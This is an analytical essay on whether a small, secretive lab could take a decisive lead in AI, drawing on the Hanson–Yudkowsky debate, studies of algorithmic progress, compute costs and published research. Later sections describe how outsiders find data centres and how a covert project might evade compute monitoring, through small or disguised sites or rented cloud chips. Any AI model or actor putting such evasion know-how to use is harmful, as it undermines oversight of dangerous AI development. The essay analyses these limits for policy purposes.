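In a 2011 debate with Hanson at Jane Street, Yudkowsky looked at what cognitive scientists already understood and guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. "Definitely not one," he said. "Not a thousand." Later he said that one or two new insights about architecture might be enough for an AI to pull ahead. He admitted that his estimate of ten was largely intuitive.

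His main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same brain areas, and the five million years since they split is too short for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery, but chimpanzees don't do science. He concluded that a small change in design can have enormous effects.

Hanson thought the important change between chimpanzees and humans was probably the ability to pass on culture, which people then used to accumulate knowledge over a very long time. He said that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them. He added that early humans had no way to share their advantage with other species. AI companies can copy one another, so the analogy with chimpanzees probably makes a runaway leader look more likely than it is.

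Yudkowsky also pointed out that the AI projects of the time shared very little. They used some published code but wrote most of their own, and they used hardly anything that other projects' programs had learned. A project that went its own way would therefore lose much less than a country that stopped trading. Hanson answered that inventors of new things often work like this, and that common standards come later. The first cars didn't have to fit an existing system of roads and filling stations, but later ones did. He added that a programming language improves faster when it has many users. Yudkowsky said he suspected that their hosts at Jane Street used a proprietary language, but an audience member corrected him, calling it "esoteric" instead.

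Yudkowsky gave what amounts to an early answer to Christiano when he said that dialling 90 percent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 percent of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some inventions are useless until they are almost exactly right, so a slightly worse version wouldn't prepare anybody for the one that works.

Hanson accepted that a small team might out-invent the rest of the field with whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model would be useless until it was correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, the first group to succeed could run many fast copies, but Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive.

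In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a more recent case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little practice. Yudkowsky said that the results, if true, would falsify Christiano's view, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same area. EfficientZero came from a small group, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the group had started from a system that DeepMind had published, and it published its own work too. The case shows that a few people can overtake a big lab on one problem when they can read the lab's work.

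### Nineteen days or three years

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a lab makes 5 percent of the field's advances, reads everything others publish, and publishes nothing itself. Suppose also that everyone else publishes everything, all advances are equally valuable, and nobody makes the same one twice.

For every 100 advances in a year, the lab has all 100 and everyone else has 95. The others make 95 a year, so they need another 5/95 of a year to catch up, which is about 19 days. The same sum gives these leads for labs of other sizes:

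| Lab's share of all advances | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 hours |
| 5% | 19 days |
| 25% | 4 months |
| 50% | 1 year |

A few people in a basement would be near the top of the table. The bottom row is a lab that invents as much as everyone else combined, and Hanson says a project would have to exceed roughly that level to take over. The lab with 5 percent could build a lead of about six months if it kept this up for ten years, but in that time others would almost certainly have some of the same ideas.

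Suppose one of the lab's five advances is worth three years of ordinary progress. The lab's lead becomes about three years, unless somebody else finds the same advance sooner. The lab is no larger or more secretive than before, and it still makes only 5 percent of the advances. So the dispute depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances.

Even if progress comes mostly from a few big advances, that alone doesn't favour a small team. If those advances go to labs in proportion to how much they invent, a lab that does 5 percent of the field's inventing has a one-in-twenty chance of finding any particular one, and a lab that does 0.1 percent has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Some lab would get far ahead, but it would probably be a large one. To argue for a small team, Yudkowsky needs to show that a few exceptional people find deep insights more often than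 their numbers suggest. He did believe this, and said the problem was to find bright enough researchers, bring them together and let them work without demanding a progress report in two years. He didn't think that adding more people or computers would solve it.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the biggest single advance in AI is still to come. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, and that it is simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody can turn any of them into a program that does what it does. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that AI developers haven't found.

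Byrnes bases his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years from the first impressive results to superintelligence on a difference between how language models learn and how a brain-like system would. Language models start quickly by imitating human text, and then developers have to work hard to take them further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it much better than any human takes very little more. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take at most two years, and possibly to happen within a single training run.

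Byrnes replies to Christiano that progress would be gradual only if the AI lacked some ingredient that it needed to be superintelligent but not to be impressive. Developers would also have to fail to find that ingredient even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of such an ingredient, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has built the system and found out where it gets stuck. If developers did get stuck, he says, they could look for tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that describe the brain in detail. His small team would therefore depend on published research almost as much as Yudkowsky's would.

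The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. To show that a simple answer can still take people a very long time to find, he also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

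Byrnes's argument also depends on language models stalling. He wrote that imitating text naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and that they would remain research tools, broadly like code editors. His test was whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help. But developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Byrnes doesn't think this will be enough either, but such practice can take a model beyond what people already know, as it did for AlphaZero in chess and Go.

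Better language models could also affect who finds the missing algorithm. If they become good enough to do original research, they can probably help search for a better way of learning, and large companies can run far more of them than a basement team can. Byrnes considered this possibility and disagreed, but wasn't sure he cared, because he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery. The possibility matters a lot for the lone-lab picture, because even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, a big company could still find it first.

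### How the old predictions turned out

The retrospective on the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate scores each of their claims by which man's followers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years or so. It gives Hanson a slight win overall.

Hanson's predictions about sharing were more accurate. He expected AI designs to converge as the field matured, and most leading systems now use one design, the transformer. An improvement to it can help with text, speech and images, and developers often reuse parts of trained models. Some readers disputed this assessment because developers still train most large models from scratch.

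He also did better on compute. In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996. Modern AI instead took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they could have otherwise. From then until 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months.

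Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts by hand. He thought it was hopeless, while Hanson considered it promising. Yudkowsky also did better than Hanson at predicting whether ordinary AI would arrive before brain emulation.

The scoring does not settle the number of insights. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One reader replied that the main difference was much more compute, and bet that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas.

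Calling the debate a slight win for Hanson understates how badly the lone-lab picture did, because that picture depends most on Yudkowsky being right about sharing and compute. The failure of Cyc also weakens Hanson's reasoning, however. Machines did need a vast amount of knowledge, as he said, but they got it from a fairly general learning method and a huge amount of text, without anyone building thousands of modules.

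### Where the gains came from

Hanson had asked for data, and researchers have since collected some. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of software for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Over several decades, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Grace found that the improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years. That is what Hanson would expect, although none of those programs was nearly as general as a language model.

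Earlier researchers estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute language models need for a given result by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which advances were responsible. They trained small models, removed or replaced newer features one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score. A feature is worth a factor of 2 if a model without it needs twice as much compute.

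Most of the features were worth less than that, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but a model with all the features achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. Counting a field's small advances therefore exaggerates their combined effect.

The researchers then tested whether some advances matter more in larger models. The older design was the LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. For an easy target, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, but for a harder one it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77 times for models of the size that developers were training in 2017. For 2023 they extrapolated the following gains:

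| Advance | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are based on their logarithms, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain.

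The progress is very lumpy, with two advances accounting for 88 percent of it. One of them is a choice of architecture, a kind of change that Hanson had never seen make a huge difference. The hypothetical advance worth three years of progress doesn't look absurd either. At the earlier group's average rate of 2.83 times a year, which already includes the transformer, a 77-fold gain would take about four years.

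These figures are less certain than they look, though. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to far larger ones. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and they say the gap might come from better data or from many small innovations they didn't test. If small innovations explain the gap, progress depended less on a few big advances than the table suggests. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

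### Big ideas that need big computers

Even if progress comes in a few large breakthroughs, a small team may not benefit much from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, a decade of algorithmic progress might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period. A small team that invented the transformer would have gained much less from it than a company that could train large models.

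The team might not have recognised its own advance, because an idea that works well at large scale can look modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some such ideas would make a small model worse. A team that could run only small experiments would discard them.

Economists have usually assumed that C = A × T, where C is an AI's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training, but they have started to change this model. Under the formula, a lab could make up for any shortage of compute with good enough ideas. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the formula is wrong for past AI development because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. The paper describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them,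 so a brilliant team with one computer would soon gain nothing from further ideas.

People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of ingenuity beating money. It used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Llama 3.1. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the research group Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek's most effective innovations also worked best at large scale. Even 2.8 million chip-hours would be a lot of computing for a small, isolated team.

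None of this shows that the next major idea will need large computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. If Byrnes's algorithm exists, it might well be an exception to the pattern.

### Data and the long tail

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "a bit of a misnomer" for this reason. Patel and Han tested the idea by training models on different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, the newest data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold increase.

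Like Gundlach and colleagues, they used small models, and they think careful data filtering may matter less for large ones. They also warn against concluding that the recipes were unimportant. Much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as a saving in small runs.

Their result fits Hanson's belief that knowledge matters more than clever design. A small team could download the same public datasets as everyone else but would gain no lead from them. To get ahead, it would need better data than its rivals, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts.

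Byrnes reviewed the same evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably produced less than a 10-fold gain since 2018. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the program to its hardware. These are guesses, but on any similar breakdown, most of the saving came from work done outside the nanochat project.

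Byrnes takes this as evidence against Hanson's view. If a big idea needs thousands of small improvements, a lone team will be too slow to find them all. But if the transformer needed little improvement after it was invented, the team that finds the next big idea may also have little left to do. Byrnes admits that one case is not strong evidence, and that he has no experience training language models.

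Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. Amodei says the gains are often around 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and he guesses that together they come to about 4 times a year. At that rate, a company that kept one of these discoveries to itself would get about seven weeks ahead with a gain of 1.2 times, six months with 2 times, and about 20 months with 10 times. Byrnes suspects that Amodei is counting some improvements twice, once as better algorithms and again as more compute. If ordinary progress is slower than Amodei thinks, a rare tenfold gain would put a company even further ahead. But a rival could cancel out the gain by using ten times as much compute, which is easier for a large company than for a small team.

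### Who made the big advances

The two largest advances in Gundlach and colleagues' table came from fairly small teams inside very large companies. Eight people at Google wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. They built on attention, a technique that researchers in Montreal had published in 2014. Even if the Google team had kept its design secret, other people already had one of the main ingredients and might have found the rest before long.

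A team at OpenAI published a rule for balancing model size and data, which led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Because the rule was public, anyone could check it, and 22 researchers at DeepMind corrected it with a better balance. If the rule had stayed inside one secretive lab, that lab might have gone on wasting its compute, much as the German physicists went on avoiding graphite.

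Small groups outside the big companies have made useful advances as well. A team of five at American universities developed and published FlashAttention, which made some training runs up to three times as fast by using the chips' memory more efficiently. So a lone lab's small size is less of a handicap than its isolation, at least when it comes to producing ideas.

These studies can only count published advances, so they would miss a breakthrough that a lab kept secret. This is a serious gap for small advances, such as Amodei's gains of 1.2 or 2 times, which companies could easily be hiding. It matters less for an advance as large as the transformer, because a lab that used one in its products would have had visibly better models than anyone else for years. But the studies would still miss a lab that kept both the idea and the model secret.

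## The chips, power and money a frontier project needs

A lab that kept its idea and its model secret would still need computers to run them on. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, researchers thought of many of AI's founding ideas in the 1950s and 60s but lacked the resources to use them. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

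### What the chips do all day

A developer needs chips for the final training run, for the experiments that come before it, and for answering users afterwards. The final run can be a small part of the total computing, although people talk about it most.

Analysts usually count chips in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. About 29,000 H100s could finish it in 100 days, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

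OpenAI has far more chips than that. Based on the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that the company has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. One run of this size would use less than half a percent of what those chips could do in a year.

Much of the rest goes on research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) use an invented example to show how a company might report its compute use, with 66 percent going to work on new capabilities. The need for compute to run experiments clearly slows researchers down. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at one stage about 1.6 times as fast, but that overall progress sped up only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because the experiments still needed compute.

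A lone lab with no customers could do without the chips that other companies use to serve theirs. But it would give up the revenue from customers, and it would still need plenty of chips if it wanted thousands of copies of its AI to do research.

### The buildings and their electricity

Epoch AI keeps a public list of the largest AI data centres. These four are near the top for both power and compute:

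| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | Compute, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 could do the 10^26-operation run in under three days if all its chips could work on it together. A site that draws 1 gigawatt uses about as much power as a city the size of San Diego. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list can together draw 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

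Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity, usually from gas, but this doesn't make them hard to find. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity at such sites, enough for 65 percent of American homes. The project also used Anthropic's compute commitments to map where the company's power would come from.

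Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips that American developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. A newcomer who ordered tens of thousands would attract attention from the seller, and probably from other customers waiting for chips. Amazon and Google also develop AI, so a lab that bought from either would reveal to a possible rival how much compute it had.

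### Who pays, and who finds out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, the document an American company needs before selling shares to the public. A November amendment put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, or very roughly $35 billion at today's prices, which is about half of what Anthropic owes for those twelve months.

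The total is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier figure depended on conditions or could be cancelled. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments that the total excludes. Much of the capacity will also serve customers, so the figure is higher than what a lab would have to spend if it only did research.

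A developer also has to find the money early. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic arranges its computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Few small groups could persuade investors to take that risk without showing them some of their work.

The investors and suppliers then know about the project and keep their own records of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. When SpaceX prepared to sell its own shares, its filing confirmed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to PitchBook's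 *Anthropic* (2026).

Even deals that a company keeps off its books can become public through lenders. Before Anthropic's filing was public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pieced together its likely contents from press reports, including a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Outsiders knew the reported size of each slice of debt and the four states where the chips would go. A government with a secret budget or a billionaire who needed no lenders could avoid most of this disclosure.

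### How outsiders find a data centre

Large data centres take so long to build that outsiders can often watch them go up. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale projects Epoch AI follows take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Epoch AI looks for the first work on the site, then signs that the equipment has power, and finally when the site reaches a gigawatt.

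The search for a data centre usually starts with published information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. The researchers also use permits, which can show what equipment a developer plans to install.

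Once researchers have found a site, they look at the cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Epoch AI says the huge chillers that carry it away are hard to hide. Researchers can estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans, and the number of chips from the power. An image in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* shows cars parked at the entrances of a Meta site in Utah and coloured smears where fans were turning, so two of the buildings were probably running. The researchers estimate that the site has 133 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 151,000 H100s.

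These estimates can be well off. TechSpot reports that the power implied by a given set of fans can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast they turn. Satellites that measure heat directly might help. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu is promoting such satellite images for independent monitoring of data centres, though it has a commercial interest because it sells them.

### How small a site could escape notice

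The mapping works much less well for small sites. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

A site that size is much smaller than Colossus 2 but large enough for the 10^26-operation training run. With the same ratio of chips to power, 100 megawatts would support computing power equal to about 117,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in about 25 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days would need only 25 megawatts. It might not need a new building, since xAI put its first Colossus in a disused appliance factory. Epoch AI measured the main building there at 0.07 square kilometres, or about ten football pitches, whereas the whole of Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometres.

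But 100 megawatts is only roughly the size at which a public survey starts to miss sites. Epoch AI mostly maps the sites of companies that aren't trying to hide them, so its results can't show how large a deliberately disguised site could be. Somebody who wanted secrecy could build underground or inside an existing industrial plant, and keep the site out of the permits and local news that Epoch AI relies on. A government searching for it would have better images than Epoch AI, as well as informers and customs records.

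A lab could also hide by renting chips from a cloud company. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, which leaves a lot that a project could rent while pretending to do something ordinary. The cloud company would know it had a large customer, but not necessarily what the customer was doing. Even a perfect analysis of satellite images of a building may not reveal who is using it.

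Overhead images can't show what a known developer is doing either. In a second example from Dean and Larsen, a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent of its compute on new capabilities instead of 66 percent. Its data centres would look the same from above. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to log every job their chips run and let auditors check the logs. Anthropic makes a related proposal in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its own compute.

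### Frontier models from smaller runs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of everyone else's at the time. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

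His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lawmakers have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating AI models, and McCandlish warned that this could miss some very capable ones. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 for large developers. A training run of that size would need only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and perhaps 2.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use.

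The news worried people who had hoped to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, considered what the news meant for Plan A, a proposal under which developers would share their algorithmic advances openly. Plan A's designers had thought sharing would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit the advances. If frontier models need less compute than the designers assumed, dangerous work could soon fit on chips that nobody monitors, and backslashN wondered whether it already could. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

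Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might cut that to a third. Somebody copying it would then still need about 10^26, and more to match later versions. These are an outsider's guesses. Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other companies' runs may be larger.

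Kaplan's disclosure seriously weakens the claim that nobody could train a frontier model in secret. It provides much less support for the idea that a small group could do so without already knowing Anthropic's methods. Anthropic found those methods partly through a great many experiments, and the figure for the final run excludes the compute used in them.

### From $1 billion to $10 million

Algorithmic progress also makes old achievements cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. If a training run costs $1 billion today, a run with the same result will cost $1 billion divided by 6^t after t years. The cost reaches $10 million when 6^t is 100, and so

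t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years.

The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Where the figure comes from | Time to fall from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 times | Earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 4.4 years |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Rumours from AI companies | 2 years |

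Cheaper chips would shorten all these times. But the $10 million covers only the final run, so a small group would need more if it had to pay for failed runs or find the better algorithms itself.

By the time the small group can afford the run, the leader has the better algorithms too, so the group's model only matches what the leader could build 2.6 years earlier. If the leader still spends $1 billion, it gets 100 times as much out of its compute as it did then. Epoch AI has also estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that continued, the leader would also be using about 60 times as much compute, for a combined effect equivalent to about 6,000 times the original run. Kaplan's figures suggest that some leaders' compute has grown more slowly, so 100 times is the safer estimate.

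The small group may also gain less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that a company can overstate its gains because many advances work better in larger runs. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. But if it ran the new algorithms on the old amount of compute, the gain would be only 2.5 times. A follower with a small budget should expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

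Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. But the difference could add up over several years for a small group with a fixed budget. If the true gain for small runs were four times a year instead of six, the wait for a $10 million run would be 3.3 years instead of 2.6.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at how well 13 of OpenAI's models predicted the company's own code after pretraining alone. The error fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. More compute and better data also reduce the error, so this doesn't mean that algorithms were improving seven times as fast. But if better algorithms account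 for much of the speedup, small groups will be able to copy today's models sooner than the table suggests, and the leaders will be further ahead by then.

### When a small group might lead

Falling costs would help small groups more if the leading companies stopped advancing. Some AI companies have discussed a common limit on how capable their models may become until they can understand and monitor them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that these discoveries could be leaked or stolen. If better algorithms cut the cost of matching a given model sixfold a year, 2.6 years of stolen progress would let a group with $10 million match a model that had cost $1 billion just before the limit began. Because the leaders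 would not have advanced in the meantime, the group could then overtake them if it ignored the limit.

A new kind of algorithm could also put a small group ahead if it worked on a few chips and the large companies didn't have it. At the extreme, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough. No one has yet built a frontier system with so little hardware, and a company that heard about the algorithm could immediately run it on a million chips.

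A small group can also use a large company's model. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Quantum computers can answer some questions after reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof shows that for yes-or-no questions this can't happen on most random inputs, so an advantage that large depends on data with some special structure. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that the start-up's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by the third day.

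A small team therefore beat every mathematician and computer scientist who had tried the problem in 18 years, as Yudkowsky might have expected of a few bright people in a basement. But the team used a model that most of those researchers couldn't use, and it didn't have to pay for the data centres, the failed experiments or the training run. A proof also takes unusually little compute to produce once someone has the model, because nobody has to train anything else to find out whether it is right. To build a better model than Anthropic's, the start-up would need a great deal of compute for its own experiments. It would also depend on a competitor that knew it was a customer and could cut off its access.

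## How published research spreads the ingredients, and what laboratories now withhold

A company can take away a start-up's access to its model, but not what the start-up has learned from its papers. Many of the main methods behind today's frontier systems first appeared in public papers, and some became famous through a competitor's product. The leading American companies have since become much less willing to publish research that would interest rivals.

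### What a developer could read

A developer starting from nothing would begin with the transformer. Google researchers published the design in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly as a better way to translate languages. They trained their best version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, so other researchers could easily try the idea.

Within a year of Google publishing the transformer, OpenAI used the half of the design that writes text to build the first GPT. It trained the model for a month on eight chips to predict the next word in about 7,000 books, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Google used the other half for BERT, which it built into its search engine. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to compete with a product that used its own design. Google had patented parts of the transformer, yet nobody pays it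 for them, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in a Chinese newspaper article, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*.

The developer would also want the scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its developers use more compute. Researchers at Baidu published early results in 2017. OpenAI published the best-known version in January 2020, with Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, as its first author. It found roughly that

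L ∝ C^−0.05,

where L is the model's error in predicting text and C is the compute, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. A thousand times as much cuts it by 29 percent. These gains look small, but a developer who can predict them can justify paying for a very large run. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, four months later. When DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on balancing model size and data, Meta drew on the correction to design its LLaMA models.

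A model that predicts text well isn't yet a good assistant. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published most of the remedy in 2017, though they were working with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two short clips of a robot and picked the better one. A second model learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices, and the robot practised to get high scores. If the two clips score a and b, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

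1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

so a clip that scores one point more than the other should win about 73 percent of the time. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the same method to written answers. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT came out of this work. Anthropic published its own version that year, along with some of its data. In 2023 a group at Stanford found a technique that doesn't need the separate scoring model, and Meta used this technique to train Llama 3.

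Developers share software too. In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch, which handles the calculations involved in training a model, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard tool in 2020. xAI trained its first Grok model with Google's JAX. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation about AI and science, LeCun credits such tools and the habit of publishing code with papers for the field's "incredible speed of progress".

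With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, a developer can skip most of this work. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week. In March 2023 a group at Stanford used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000 practice examples, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them to make a fairly good assistant for less than $600. They didn't have to pay for Meta's training run or collect the human feedback that OpenAI had used.

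Public sources are weakest on training data. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland did release its model's weights, data and training code, so developers can share all three if they choose to. The missing recipes matter because, in Patel and Han's small-scale tests, newer data saved more compute than newer model designs did.

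### Why companies publish

Companies published their discoveries partly to recruit researchers. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies attracted academics for a decade with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explains that the most capable young researchers care most about being able to publish because they have the most to gain from demonstrating their ability.

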